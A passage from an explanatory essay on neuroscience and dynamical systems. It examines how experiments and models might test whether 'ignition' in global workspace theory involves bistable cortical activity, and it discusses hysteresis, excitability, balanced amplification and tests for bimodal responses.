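The method also predicts the thresholds in a sweep. Angeli and Sontag (2003), in *Multi-Stability in Monotone Input/Output Systems*, analyze a system of two components that inhibit each other, in which an outside stimulus v multiplies the feedback signal. The steady states are the points where the curve crosses the line y = u/v, which becomes less steep as v grows. They cross once at low activity when v is below about 0.8, three times when v is between about 0.8 and 1.35, and once at high activity when v is above about 1.35. The system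 should therefore switch on at about 1.35 as v slowly rises and switch off at about 0.8 as v slowly falls.

The proof depends on several conditions:

- With the loop cut, the system must settle into a single stable state for every constant u. If another feedback loop inside it is bistable, the experimenter has cut in the wrong place.
- The system must be monotone, meaning that a higher input or a higher starting state never leads to a lower state later. In practice it must have no negative feedback loops, in which an increase in some component eventually acts to reduce it.
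- The signal must reach every part of the system, every part must affect the output, and activity must stay within bounds.
- The curve must not merely touch the diagonal, with a slope of exactly 1.

If these conditions hold, the system ends up in one of the stable states from almost any starting point. If the system is not monotone, counting crossings can give the wrong number of stable states. Angeli and Sontag give a predator-prey example whose curve rises steadily and crosses the diagonal three times. None of its three steady states is stable, and in simulation the system oscillates indefinitely.

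Negative loops in the cortex are a serious obstacle to using this method on brains. Excitatory neurons drive inhibitory neurons, which suppress them in turn. If the cut network still has a single settled output for each signal, the crossings give the steady states of the whole network, but the slopes no longer guarantee that any of them is stable. An experimenter would also have to replace all the long-distance feedback with a signal they control, which is feasible in a simulation but hardly in a living person.

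### Raising and lowering visibility

Experiments on people have therefore relied on sweeps. In *The neural structures expressing perceptual hysteresis in visual letter recognition* (2002), Kleinschmidt and colleagues raised and lowered the contrast of letters while recording brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). They noted that the contrast at which people perceive something may depend on whether contrast is rising or falling, and they treated hysteresis in brain activity as a signature of awareness. Avidan and Behrmann's commentary, *Correlations between the fMRI BOLD signal and visual perception* (2002), distinguishes regions that were briefly active when the percept changed from regions that showed a longer-lasting hysteresis while the percept persisted. The longer-lasting hysteresis may have arisen because visual areas interacted with higher ones to maintain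 the percept.

Ignition predicts this kind of activity, but the sweep leaves other explanations open. The fMRI signal tracks blood oxygen and peaks several seconds after the neurons fire, so an experimenter has to rule out this lag as an explanation. People are also looking for an unknown letter while the contrast rises, but by the time it falls they have already recognised the letter and only have to keep seeing it.

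Melloni and colleagues studied the effect of such knowledge directly in *Expectations Change the Signatures and Timing of Electrophysiological Correlates of Perceptual Awareness* (2011). They varied the strength of the sensory evidence and people's expectations while recording electrical brain responses and how visible the stimulus seemed. Expectations changed both the form and the timing of the responses that accompany awareness. A late brain response that differs between rising and falling contrast could therefore reflect different expectations, even in a system with one stable state for each combination of stimulus and expectation.

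In *Untangling Perceptual Memory*, Schwiedrzik, Ruff and colleagues (2014) showed 30 people a grid of dots that could be seen as lines running in either of two directions. The grid appeared for 800 milliseconds. They changed the spacing of the dots in seven steps to favour one direction or the other, rather than sweeping visibility. After the viewers reported what they saw, a second grid appeared for 300 milliseconds. This grid was always the same and fitted three directions equally well, so any preference for one of them had to come from what went before.

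The first grid affected how people saw the second in two opposite ways. If they had seen lines in a given direction in the first grid, the odds that they would see that direction again were about 14 times as high as if they had seen the other direction. But the more strongly the spacing of the first grid had favoured a direction, the less likely they were to see it in the second. Over the whole range of spacings, this changed the odds by a factor of almost four. Perception researchers call the first effect hysteresis and the second adaptation, in which a sensory system responds less to what it has just processed. Neither effect depended on the size of the other.

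In 20 of these people, fMRI linked hysteresis to a network of higher visual, parietal and frontal areas, and adaptation to early visual cortex. The higher areas overlap with those that global workspace theory emphasises, but they responded less when people saw the same direction twice. Schwiedrzik and colleagues explain the carry-over with a model in which the brain combines the evidence with a prior expectation, and seeing a direction once raises its prior probability. That model reproduces the effect without self-sustaining activity. People were also conscious of the dots whichever direction they saw, so even a bistable choice between the directions would not show that the boundary between seeing and not seeing is bistable.

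### Other causes of different thresholds in people

Memory of a percept can last far longer than an ignited state is thought to last. When people look at an ambiguous figure continuously, their percept usually switches every few seconds. Leopold, Wilke and colleagues (2002) found in *Stable perception of visually ambiguous patterns* that interrupting the viewing could stabilise the percept, so that one percept often dominated for more than 10 minutes. Some memory of the percept must have persisted while people did not see the pattern. In a visibility sweep, a similar memory could help people keep recognising a letter as it fades.

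What people know about the task also matters. Martin, Kösem and van Wassenhove (2015), in *Hysteresis in Audiovisual Synchrony Perception*, asked people whether the last sound and flash in a sequence had come at the same time. Their answers showed hysteresis when no cue had told them which pair they would judge. It made no difference whether the interval between sound and flash had stayed constant or changed gradually during the sequence, so the effect did not require a gradual sweep.

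Adaptation usually works against the other causes. After a long look at a strong stimulus, the visual system responds less, so a fading letter may vanish sooner. The thresholds can then move closer together or even change places, which psychologists call negative hysteresis. Liaci, Fischer and colleagues (2018), in *Positive and negative hysteresis effects*, looked for both positive and negative hysteresis with nine versions of the Mona Lisa, from sad to happy, and nine versions of an ambiguous cube. A sweep that finds no gap is weak evidence against bistability, because adaptation may have cancelled the gap.

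People may also be slow or reluctant to change their answer. *Spatially dynamic binaural cues have a larger influence on auditory stream segregation*, a 2026 study of when listeners hear two sounds as separate streams, addresses this objection. A uniform delay in responding would affect all stimuli equally, but the hysteresis was strongest where the two sounds were hardest to tell apart. This is a good argument against a uniform delay but a less convincing one against reluctance, because people are most likely to stick with their last answer when they are unsure.

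Brain imaging does not easily show whether the percept or the decision persists. *Positive hysteresis in emotion recognition* linked the persistence of a perceived facial expression to visual areas that process faces and to the anterior insula, which it describes as passing information to areas involved in decisions. The anterior insula was also implicated in the experiment with dots, but it could be involved in either kind of persistence. *Same stimulus, same temporal context, different percept* notes that researchers distinguish effects of the previous stimulus, percept, choice and movement, and still disagree on whether hysteresis and adaptation have one mechanism or two.

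### Controls for a bistable workspace

Some of these causes are fairly easy to control. Slower sweeps, with pauses at each contrast, reduce the effects of reaction time and of the delay in the fMRI signal. Telling people the letter before each half of the sweep gives them the same knowledge when contrast is rising as when it is falling, and varying the contrast at which the sweep reverses keeps them from predicting when the letter will appear or fade. Liaci and colleagues showed their pictures in random order as well as in rising and falling order, which provides a baseline for checking whether one direction or both shift the responses.

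To deal with response habits, Schwiedrzik and colleagues randomized the position of the answers, and so the button for each, on every trial. People therefore couldn't reliably repeat an answer by pressing the same button, though they could still repeat the same judgement. An experimenter can go further by including trials with no letter, asking people to choose between two letters even when they see neither, or recording brain activity without asking for a report.

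Blank intervals help to distinguish memory from self-sustaining activity. The screen should stay blank between contrasts for longer than ignited activity lasts, which was 200 to 300 milliseconds in Dehaene and Changeux's simulation. A workspace that falls back to its low state when its input ends will then start every step from the same state, so its two thresholds should coincide. If they still differ, memory or expectation is probably the cause. The control is imperfect because people may keep the letter in mind during the blank, which, according to the workspace theory, itself requires activity in the workspace.

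Recordings from several areas can show where the bistability is. If early visual activity follows contrast in the same way whether contrast is rising or falling, while activity across the workspace has a different threshold for each direction, the bistability is unlikely to be in the early visual areas. It could still be in a smaller decision network, so the experimenter would have to check that the gap between thresholds appears together in distant areas and persists when people have no decision to make.

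The most direct test would copy the frog-egg experiment. The experimenter would bring the letter to the same intermediate contrast from below and from above, and hold it there long enough to see whether the two brain responses converge. If they stayed different, the experimenter could then briefly disturb the activity, for example with a flash that masks the letter. In a bistable workspace, a strong enough disturbance should switch the activity from high to low, and the activity should stay low after the flash ends, even though the contrast is the same and the person still knows which letter is there. If memory and expectation had kept the letter visible, it should usually become visible again after the flash.

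## Activity that outlasts its input

Testing the third mark of ignition takes only one brief stimulus, whereas a sweep of contrast takes many seconds, which gives memory, expectation and adaptation time to act. The experimenter turns an input on and off, then records what the network does. Activity is self-sustaining if the network's own feedback maintains it. But activity can also outlast its input for other reasons, as a bell keeps ringing after it is struck, so the experimenter has to find out why it persists.

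### How long a pulse must last

In the one-variable model with k = 4, θ = 1 and w = 2, the activity at zero input is stable at 0.02 and 0.98, with an unstable state between them at 0.50. A pulse of input switches the system on if it raises the activity above 0.50 before the pulse ends.

Suppose the pulse is so strong that it saturates the response, which makes the fraction in the equation practically 1. The equation then reduces to τ dx/dt = 1 − x, and activity that starts at 0.02 follows

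x(t) = 1 − 0.98 e^(−t/τ).

It reaches 0.50 at t = τ ln(0.98/0.50), or about 0.67τ. If the pulse is slightly shorter, the activity is still below 0.50 when it ends, and it sinks back to 0.02. If the pulse is slightly longer, feedback carries the activity up to 0.98, where it stays. Weaker pulses have to last longer:

| Input during the pulse | Shortest pulse that switches the system on |
|---|---|
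| Strong enough to saturate the response | 0.67τ |
| 1.0 | 0.82τ |
| 0.5 | 2.2τ |
| 0.3 | 11τ |
| 0.266 or less | none |

No pulse works in the last row because the low stable state still exists at those inputs and keeps activity low. A steady background input makes switching easier. With a background of 0.1, the unstable state moves from 0.50 to 0.40, and a saturating pulse needs to last only 0.47τ.

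However, a critical duration is not evidence of feedback, because a saturating pulse also takes about 0.67τ to bring the activity to one half when w = 0. If a person reported seeing a stimulus whenever the activity passed that level, the shortest visible pulse would be the same in both systems. The two systems differ only after the pulse, when the activity without feedback falls back at once.

In *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007) note that people in masking experiments see a flashed stimulus only if the mask follows it by more than about 50 milliseconds. In models of conscious access, this is the time feedback loops need to establish sustained activity. That may be right, but any process that takes time to build up would also have such a threshold.

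### The simulations of Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux

The 2005 simulation has the same four-level hierarchy as the one from 2003. Each level has two columns, one for each of two rival stimuli. A column consists of 120 neurons in the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays sensory signals.

A long enough stimulus produces two peaks of firing in the lowest area. The first comes from the upward signal, and its length depends on the length of the stimulus. The second comes from the higher areas' feedback. When Dehaene and Changeux disabled the downward connections, only the first peak remained. This is good evidence that feedback sustains the activity, because the stimulus and the upward connections stayed the same.

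The critical duration depends on how alert the simulated brain is. The modellers represented alertness with a steady current, in place of the chemicals that the brainstem releases during waking. When this current was high, a 5-millisecond stimulus could be enough for ignition. At lower levels, the stimulus had to last 15 milliseconds or more than 30, and at the lowest levels no stimulus caused ignition. The steady current acts much like the background input in the one-variable model.

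When a short stimulus causes ignition, the length of the activity hardly depends on the length of the stimulus. With one set of parameters, any stimulus long enough to ignite the network but shorter than 230 milliseconds produced about 230 milliseconds of activity. With longer stimuli, the activity lasted about as long as the stimulus. Dehaene and Changeux compare this with an experiment by Robert Efron, in which people judged all flashes below a certain length to last about 130 milliseconds. The resemblance is suggestive, but they acknowledge that local processes in the visual system could also make a flash seem longer than it was.

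An ignited set of neurons also inhibits competing sets. In both simulations, a second stimulus that arrived during ignition could fail to ignite the network, even though it sent a brief wave of activity up through the areas. The modellers used this to explain the attentional blink, in which people miss the second of two targets that appear in quick succession.

The activity ends because of spike-rate adaptation, a current that builds up in a neuron as it fires and makes further firing harder. This current eventually outweighs the excitation the neurons receive from one another. When Dehaene and Changeux removed it, the activity lasted "essentially ad infinitum". They caution that the duration of 200 to 300 milliseconds depends on their choice of parameters. The simulation therefore shows that a network can ignite for a fixed time, but it does not predict how long ignition lasts in a brain.

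### Strong signals without a second stable state

Frontal areas can respond strongly without self-sustaining activity. Joglekar, Mejias and colleagues (2017), in *Inter-areal balanced amplification enhances signal propagation in a large-scale circuit model*, simulated 29 areas of the macaque cortex, using measured strengths for the connections between them. They wanted a signal to travel from the primary visual area, V1, to area 24c, at the top of the hierarchy, without fading or growing out of control.

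With excitation alone, it was difficult to carry a signal to area 24c while keeping the network stable. When the strength of long-range excitation was 34 units, a 250-millisecond pulse shrank about 10,000-fold on its way to area 24c. At 36 units, activity grew exponentially throughout the network. Increasing long-range excitation and local inhibition together made the signal in area 24c about 100 times as strong, and the network remained stable, with activity rising and then returning to its baseline.

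The principle, which Murphy and Miller had described for local circuits in 2009, works even in a pair of linear equations. Let E be the activity of an excitatory group and N the activity of an inhibitory group, both measured from their resting levels:

τ dE/dt = −E + b(E − N)

τ dN/dt = −N + b(E − N).

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the difference E − N simply decays as e^(−t/τ). If a brief input sets E to 1 and leaves N at 0, the excitatory activity is then

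E(t) = (1 + bt/τ) e^(−t/τ).

With b = 10, E rises from 1 to 4.1 at 0.9τ after the input has ended and does not fall below 1 again until 3.6τ, although the only stable state is rest. At first there is little inhibition to limit excitation, but inhibition soon grows enough to bring it back down. If N could not change, E would grow without limit.

Real cortex seems to meet the conditions for temporary growth. *What is the dynamical regime of cerebral cortex?* (Ahmadian and Miller, 2021) reports strong evidence that several areas, including the primary visual and somatosensory cortex, depend on inhibition to stabilise excitation that would otherwise run away or collapse. Temporary growth is therefore a realistic alternative to ignition as an explanation when a late response is larger than the early one.

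Balanced amplification does not need bistability. The simpler of Joglekar and colleagues' models tracks only average firing rates, and each group's rate is proportional to its net input as long as that input is positive. In that range the equations are linear, like the pair above, and a linear system cannot have two separate stable states under the same input.

A more detailed version with individual spiking neurons did have a threshold. As Joglekar and colleagues increased the current into V1, activity appeared in the visual areas first, and the prefrontal areas responded only at higher currents. Without feedback connections, even a strong input did not reach the prefrontal areas. Shuffling the connection strengths removed the threshold. Joglekar and colleagues take these results as support for ignition. The results support a threshold for frontal activity that depends on feedback. But the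 plots give the peak response in each area, which cannot show whether the activity would have persisted, so it remains unclear whether the spiking network had a second stable state.

An experimenter can detect temporary growth by varying the strength of the pulse. In a linear network, a pulse twice as strong doubles the response at every moment, so the two curves match once the experimenter divides each by its peak. If a network has a self-sustaining state, any pulse strong enough to switch it on leaves its activity at the same level. Spiking thresholds can disturb the match, so it also helps to check whether the activity settles at a plateau or only passes through a maximum.

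### Models that build in two stable states

In the whole-brain model from *Cortical ignition dynamics is tightly linked to the core organisation*, ignition requires bistability by definition. The model has 66 areas, with connections estimated from brain scans of five men, and receives no stimulus. The modellers ran the two-start test at each strength of the long-range connections, starting once from low activity and once from high.

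When connections were just strong enough to allow ignition, 11 of the 66 areas could stay highly active. These were the 11 areas most strongly connected to one another. Stronger connections recruited more areas, up to 59. The 11 lie mostly along the midline towards the back of the brain. They include primary visual cortex but no prefrontal area, which fits poorly with a theory that emphasises prefrontal cortex. This result may partly depend on the connection map used, since two other maps of human connections gave different sets of areas.

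Every randomised version of the connections also produced bistability for some range of strengths, so the bistability of a brain-like model is weak evidence that the brain uses bistability. The human pattern differed from the randomised ones in that it needed weaker connections for ignition and recruited areas more gradually. Because the model has no adaptation, nothing in it ends an ignited state.

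In *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access* (2025), Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues aimed to explain how a signal reaches frontal areas and how it persists there. They note that earlier models based on measured connections, including one by Joglekar and colleagues, had not reproduced the late sustained activity seen in experiments. Their model has 40 areas of the macaque cortex, each with two excitatory groups of neurons and one inhibitory group.

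In the simulated task, V1 received a weak current for 50 milliseconds. Its response grew roughly in line with the current and ended soon after the current did. On some trials, many frontal and parietal areas became highly active after about 200 milliseconds and stayed that way. The modellers counted a trial as a detection if area 9/46d, in the prefrontal cortex, kept firing above 15 spikes per second. On other trials with the same stimulus, frontal activity rose briefly and fell back, or did not rise at all. The trials differed only in random noise. Their clustering into two outcomes is a separate mark of ignition.

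A simplified circuit with one excitatory and one inhibitory group shows why. Before the stimulus, its excitatory activity has stable states near 0 and 0.5 and an unstable one near 0.2. The stimulus temporarily removes the low state, so activity starts to climb towards the high one, at a speed that varies with the noise. As in the one-variable model, the outcome depends on whether activity has passed the unstable state when the stimulus ends. Klatzmann and colleagues call this a dynamic bifurcation because the stimulus changes the number of stable states only briefly.

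The model uses two types of receptor for the excitatory transmitter glutamate: fast AMPA receptors and the slower NMDA receptors that also appeared in the 2003 simulation. The modellers varied the receptors and target neurons of the connections between areas. Depending on the combination, a strong stimulus caused activity that died away, persisted in the whole cortex, or persisted only in association areas, which combine information from several sources. Only the last pattern resembled the recordings. It occurred only when upward connections excited other excitatory neurons mainly through AMPA receptors, and downward connections reached both excitatory and inhibitory neurons with a larger contribution from NMDA receptors.

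Connections within each area also mattered. When NMDA receptors supplied 20% of local excitation, the frontal and parietal areas sustained an unrealistic average of 173 spikes per second. At 80% the average was 40, and at 100% the network was no longer bistable. Bistability therefore also required fast receptors, because they helped to start the activity that the slow NMDA receptors then sustained.

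The model also predicted that higher areas have a smaller share of NMDA receptors than sensory areas. Versions with realistic ignition had this pattern, and the other versions did not. Klatzmann and colleagues checked the prediction against receptor measurements from 109 regions of the macaque cortex and found that the NMDA share fell as position in the hierarchy rose, with a correlation of −0.81. When they gave the model the measured receptor proportions, it still ignited.

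This is better support than a match to a response curve, because the modellers derived the prediction from the dynamics and tested it on a different kind of data. But it supports the receptor mechanism more directly than it supports bistability, since a cortex with the same receptors could have other dynamics. The modellers also chose parameters that made area 9/46d bistable. They did not fit the other areas this way, so the finding that about 17 areas had the same dynamics is more informative.

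### Slow decay

A system can stay active for a long time just because it is almost bistable. In the one-variable model with k = 4 and θ = 1, activity always falls back after a pulse if w is below 1.682. Falling from full activity to one half takes 0.7τ at w = 0, about 14τ at w = 1.65 and about 70τ at w = 1.68. The fall is slow near w = 1.682 because feedback almost balances decay around the activity level where a second stable state would appear if w were slightly higher.

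On a short recording, the activity at w = 1.68 would look like a plateau. The experimenter can test whether it is one by briefly pushing the activity down and watching whether it recovers. At w = 2, activity that a disturbance has lowered from 0.98 to 0.70 climbs back to 0.98. At w = 1.65, activity at 0.70 keeps falling, and it dies out sooner than it would have without the disturbance. An upward push is less useful because activity above the near-balanced level falls back towards it in both cases.

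Brain areas may also respond slowly without being close to a bifurcation. Li, Li and Wang, in *A hierarchy of time constants and reliable signal propagation*, identified a range of timescales in recordings from marmoset cortex. Association areas integrate information slowly, while sensory areas process it quickly. Activity should therefore last longer in frontal areas than in visual ones even without ignition.

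Simple decay can last as long as ignition does in the simulations. If activity decays with a time constant of 100 milliseconds and starts at ten times the lowest detectable level, it remains detectable for 100 × ln 10, or 230 milliseconds. Doubling the starting level adds only 69 milliseconds. With noisy data, such durations could seem almost independent of the stimulus, so experimenters should compare activity levels as well as durations.

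*Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* illustrates the problem with recordings from electrodes inside the skull. Masked words that people did not see caused activity in several cortical areas, mostly within the first 300 milliseconds and without coherent activity between distant areas. The paper attributes this to a wave that passes through the areas and quickly dissipates. But only the unseen words were masked, and a mask can cut short a slow decay as well as prevent ignition. Comparing trials in which people saw or missed the same stimulus avoids this difficulty.

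### Excitable systems and adaptation

A system can give a large response of fixed size and length although rest is its only stable state. Such systems are called excitable. The standard example is the FitzHugh–Nagumo model, which Richard FitzHugh proposed in 1961 as a simplified account of how a neuron fires a spike:

dv/dt = v − v³/3 − n + I

dn/dt = ε(v + 0.7 − 0.8n).

The variable v changes fast and resembles the neuron's voltage. The variable n is a slow recovery process that pulls v down, and the small number ε sets its speed. With no input, the system always eventually returns to rest at v = −1.20 and n = −0.62.

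v can make a long detour on its way back. If n stayed fixed at −0.62, v would have two stable states, at −1.20 and 1.99, with an unstable one at −0.79. When ε is small, a push that takes v clearly past −0.79 sends it up towards the high state. While v is high, n slowly rises, and when n reaches 0.67, the high state disappears and v drops. The high phase lasts about 0.6/ε, so halving the speed of recovery roughly doubles it. The threshold is not perfectly sharp, because a push of just the right size can produce a medium-sized detour, but such pushes are extremely rare when ε is small.

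Adding adaptation to the one-variable model has a similar effect. Suppose that activity builds up a fatigue a, which acts as a negative input:

T da/dt = −a + gx,

where T is much longer than τ and g sets the strength of the fatigue. With w = 2 and g = 0.5, a strong pulse first switches the system on as before. Fatigue then builds up until a reaches 0.266, the size of negative input at which the high state disappears. This takes about 0.84T, or 250 milliseconds if T is 300 milliseconds. Once fatigue has fully caught up with the activity, it cancels 0.5x of the 2x that the system feeds back to itself. The steady states at zero input are then those of the model with w = 1.5, for which only the low state exists.

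With g below about 0.3, the high state lasts indefinitely despite the fatigue. The same network can therefore be permanently bistable or excitable, depending on the strength of its adaptation. In Dehaene and Changeux's simulation, ignition likewise lasts for a fixed time with adaptation and indefinitely without it. At high levels of alertness, their network also ignited repeatedly without a stimulus. The FitzHugh–Nagumo model similarly fires repeated spikes under a suitable steady input.

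The brief downward push that exposes slow decay cannot reveal excitability, because an excitable system in its high phase also recovers from a small push. The experimenter needs to look at the slow process instead. One way is to give a second strong pulse shortly after the activity ends. In the one-variable model with fatigue, no pulse can start lasting activity until a falls back below 0.266, whereas a bistable system without fatigue can switch on again at once. A more direct way is to block the slow process. If the activity then continues indefinitely, as in the 2005 simulation, the network has two stable states when adaptation does not interfere.

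### How long ignited activity must last

In experiments, the activity accompanying conscious detection lasts a few hundred milliseconds, yet a stable state should last until something disturbs it. Adaptation ends ignition in Dehaene and Changeux's simulation, but in Klatzmann and colleagues' model, the high activity continued until the trial ended or the modellers removed a steady signal representing vigilance. Such persistence may suit an animal that has to remember a stimulus, but the model does not explain why the activity would end by itself in a few hundred milliseconds.

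Random noise could also end ignition by pushing a bistable network past its unstable state. The duration of the activity would then vary widely. In the simplest case, the chance that the activity ends in the next 10 milliseconds is the same however long it has already lasted, so many episodes are short and a few are very long. Adaptation instead makes the durations cluster around a typical value. Measuring durations on single trials would help distinguish these explanations, whereas an average over trials shows a gradual decline in both cases.

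Lasting activity may also have more to do with reporting a stimulus than with seeing it. *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks* compares brain signals with and without a report. The signals of conscious perception that did not depend on a report were early and transient, while the late, persistent ones did depend on it. If that pattern is general, a test for consciousness that requires long-lasting activity would detect preparation to answer rather than consciousness itself.

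Klatzmann and colleagues cite contrary evidence from a 2021 experiment by Sergent and colleagues, in which frontal and parietal areas continued to show bifurcation-like dynamics when people made no report, while activity in areas that prepare movements disappeared. A transient signal can also last the 100 to 200 milliseconds that Dehaene requires, so the two findings may conflict less than they seem to. They still make it risky to treat activity lasting a second or more as part of ignition.

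No fixed duration can distinguish ignition from decay, because a slow enough decay can outlast any limit. It is better to compare how long the activity lasts with how quickly the network corrects a small disturbance. In the high state of the one-variable model with w = 2, small disturbances fade with a time constant of 1.2τ. If adaptation takes 100τ to end that state, the network has time to return to the high level after many disturbances, whereas simple decay has no high level to return to.

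### Permanent bistability, temporary bistability or excitability

If ignition requires permanent bistability, the model in *Cortical ignition dynamics is tightly linked to the core organisation* qualifies, and so does Klatzmann and colleagues' model as long as the vigilance signal is on. But Dehaene and Changeux's simulation, one of the main sources of the idea of ignition, does not. This requirement would also mean that something outside the active network has to end every conscious content. A new stimulus or inhibition from a competing content could often do so, but it is hard to see why one would always arrive within a fraction of a second.

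Excitability alone is too weak a criterion for ignition. A forest fire spreads through an excitable system, in which each tree burns briefly and sets fire to its neighbours. A wave of activity could cross the whole cortex in the same way, with each area falling silent soon after activating the next. Every area would receive the signal, but the areas would not keep one another active. According to workspace theory, distant areas hold the same content together for a time, so such a wave should not count as ignition, however large and sudden it is.

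Temporary bistability fits the theory best. Under this criterion, the network must have two stable states while its slow processes, such as adaptation, are roughly constant, but those processes may later eliminate the high state. This agrees with Dehaene's description of ignition as metastable. The criterion includes both the 2005 simulation and the permanently bistable models, and excludes balanced amplification in a linear network. It also includes excitable systems that recover slowly enough to produce a real plateau, such as the FitzHugh–Nagumo model of a single neuron when ε is small. Only the further requirement that activity be widespread excludes that model.

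Temporary bistability is harder to establish than permanent bistability. A modeller can freeze the adaptation in a simulation and look for two stable states, but an experimenter studying a person can only disturb the activity at different moments and check whether it recovers from small disturbances, ends after large ones and ends by itself after a typical time. Looped artificial networks usually have no built-in adaptation, so an experimenter can test them directly for a state that persists indefinitely.

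## Two clusters of outcomes at threshold

An experimenter can look for two clusters of outcomes by presenting the same stimulus many times, at a strength people detect about half the time, and recording the response on every trial. If the system can ignite, the responses should form a strong cluster and a weak one, as they do in Klatzmann and colleagues' simulated cortex. The method works even if adaptation ends the ignited state after a few hundred milliseconds. But a system with one stable state can also produce two clusters, and the responses can form a single cluster even when the system has two stable states.

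### Ratings of visibility

In *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?* (2004), Sergent and Dehaene looked for clusters in people's reports during the attentional blink, using a word as the second target. People rated the word's visibility on a continuous scale. They could choose a middle value but mostly used the two ends. They either identified a word shown during the blink just as well as one shown outside it, or did not detect it at all.

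Del Cul and colleagues found a similar pattern in the masking experiment with digits. After each trial, 12 people judged whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5 and moved a cursor along a scale from "not seen" to "maximal visibility". Their ratings exceeded 25% of the scale on 0.3% of trials with no digit and on 97.4% of trials in which the mask came 100 milliseconds after the digit. At intermediate delays, the ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale and were rarest around 25%. With 25% as the cut-off between seen and unseen, the average threshold was a delay of 44 milliseconds.

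These clusters consist of reports, so they may arise because people treat a continuous scale as a yes-or-no question. Pooling people with different thresholds can also create two clusters, because a delay that makes the digit easy to see for one person may hide it from another. In this experiment, thresholds had a standard deviation of 10.5 milliseconds across people. Digits rated "not seen" still had an effect: at delays of 50 and 66 milliseconds, people were better than chance at comparing them with the number 5.

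In the brain recordings, at a delay of 50 milliseconds, seen and unseen digits evoked the same average activity until about 270 milliseconds, after which the seen digits evoked more. This difference does not establish that the trials form two clusters, because sorting trials by report produces two different averages even if activity is spread evenly. For example, if activity were uniform between 0 and 1 and people reported seeing a digit whenever it exceeded 0.5, the averages would be 0.75 for seen digits and 0.25 for unseen ones. Researchers have to examine the distribution of single trials to find clusters.

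### Sounds in noise

*Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* does this for hearing. Twenty people listened to continuous noise in which a vowel sometimes sounded for 200 milliseconds, at one of five strengths from −13 to −5 decibels relative to the noise. Each session contained 160 trials at each strength and 160 with noise alone. In the active session, people identified the vowel and rated how audible it was. In the passive session, on another day, they had no task involving the sounds. Instead, they answered quiz questions, responded to a green circle and occasionally said what was on their minds.

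Sergent and colleagues recorded electrical activity from 64 electrodes on the scalp and reduced it to one number per trial. For each person and each moment, they trained a classifier to separate trials with the strongest vowel from trials with noise alone. They measured how far each remaining trial lay from the classifier's boundary. This distance is a weighted sum of the electrode signals, so the classifier itself did not force the trials into two groups.

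They fitted several models to this measure of activity, a. In the unimodal model, a vowel of strength s produces a single bell-shaped cluster:

p(a | s) = N(a; μ(s), σ(s)), with σ(s) = mμ(s) + b.

Here N is a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and standard deviation σ(s). The mean rises along an S-shaped curve, which may be very steep, and the standard deviation changes in proportion to it. In the bifurcation model, each trial belongs to a high state with probability β(s) and otherwise to a low state:

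p(a | s) = β(s) N(a; μ_high(s), σ) + (1 − β(s)) N(a; μ_noise, σ),

β(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(s − s₀))).

A stronger vowel makes the high state more likely and can also raise the activity within it. Activity in the low state stays at the level that noise alone produces. The baseline was a null model in which the vowel has no effect.

Sergent and colleagues estimated each model's parameters from four-fifths of a person's trials and tested its predictions on the rest. This guards against the bifurcation model winning merely because it has seven parameters and the unimodal model has six. They repeated the comparison for every 30 milliseconds of the recording and calculated the probability that each model was the most common one in the population. The unimodal model was ahead until about 250 milliseconds after the vowel. Between 250 and 700 milliseconds, the probability for the bifurcation model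 was mostly above 95%. The unimodal model then led until 900 milliseconds.

The bifurcation model passed two further tests. It implies that a stronger vowel increases activity only when people hear it. Between 300 and 400 milliseconds, the effect of vowel strength differed between heard and unheard trials (p = 0.011). The model could also classify trials as heard or unheard from brain activity, although Sergent and colleagues had not used people's answers to fit it. It scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

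In the passive session, the late positive wave that Del Cul and colleagues had linked to awareness disappeared, so it probably reflects the decision about what to report. Other late activity continued until about 700 milliseconds and again varied most at intermediate vowel strengths. It also predicted whether people would say the sound was on their minds, as they did in 19% of their answers. This is good evidence that the late split does not depend on a report, but weaker evidence for ignition of a whole workspace because, as Sergent and colleagues acknowledge, this activity might have come only from the temporal lobes, which contain the auditory cortex.

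### Tests for two clusters

The variance across trials offers a simple first test. If a proportion β of trials belongs to a high cluster and the rest to a low one, each with standard deviation σ, and their means differ by D, the total variance is

σ² + β(1 − β)D².

The standard deviation is largest when β is one half. With σ = 0.2 and D = 1, it rises from 0.20 for very weak stimuli to 0.54 at threshold, then falls back to 0.20 for strong ones. In the unimodal model of Sergent and colleagues, the standard deviation can only rise or fall steadily as the mean increases. Before 200 milliseconds, the measured variability was flat or rose slightly with vowel strength. Later it peaked around −9 to −7 decibels, near the hearing threshold. The variability of the audibility ratings had a similar peak in every participant, so differences between people's thresholds cannot explain it.

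This test needs a continuous measure. A yes-or-no answer with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 50% whatever the mechanism. Ratings near either end of a scale have little room to vary, which can also make the variance peak in the middle.

A second approach is to fit the responses at one stimulus strength with a single normal distribution and then with a mixture of two. The mixture can always fit at least as well, because it includes the single distribution as a special case. Researchers therefore compare the models on trials they did not use for fitting, or penalise the mixture for its extra parameters. Even if the mixture clearly does better, the responses may form a single lopsided cluster, which two normal curves can also describe. An equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard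 deviations apart.

Hartigan's dip test does not assume that the clusters are normally distributed. It uses the cumulative curve, which gives the fraction of responses at or below each value. If the distribution has one peak, this curve bends upwards before the peak and downwards after it. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the observed curve and the closest curve of that shape. It approaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the responses have one value and half have another. Researchers usually judge whether a dip is larger than chance would produce by comparing it with the dips in random samples of the same size from a flat distribution.

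A large dip is evidence against a single peak, but a small dip is only weak evidence for one, because the dip test can miss a second cluster that is small or overlaps the first. The test also assumes continuous data. On an 11-point rating scale, many responses have exactly the same value, and the test may treat these ties as separate peaks.

### Two clusters from one stable state

All of these tests describe the distribution of responses and leave its cause open. Even the single artificial unit without feedback, which has only one stable state, can produce two clusters. Its response to an input x is

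y = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − c)/s)),

where c is the threshold and s is now the scale of the curve, equal to 1/k, so a smaller s makes the curve steeper. Suppose that the threshold varies from trial to trial, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, while the input stays at the average threshold.

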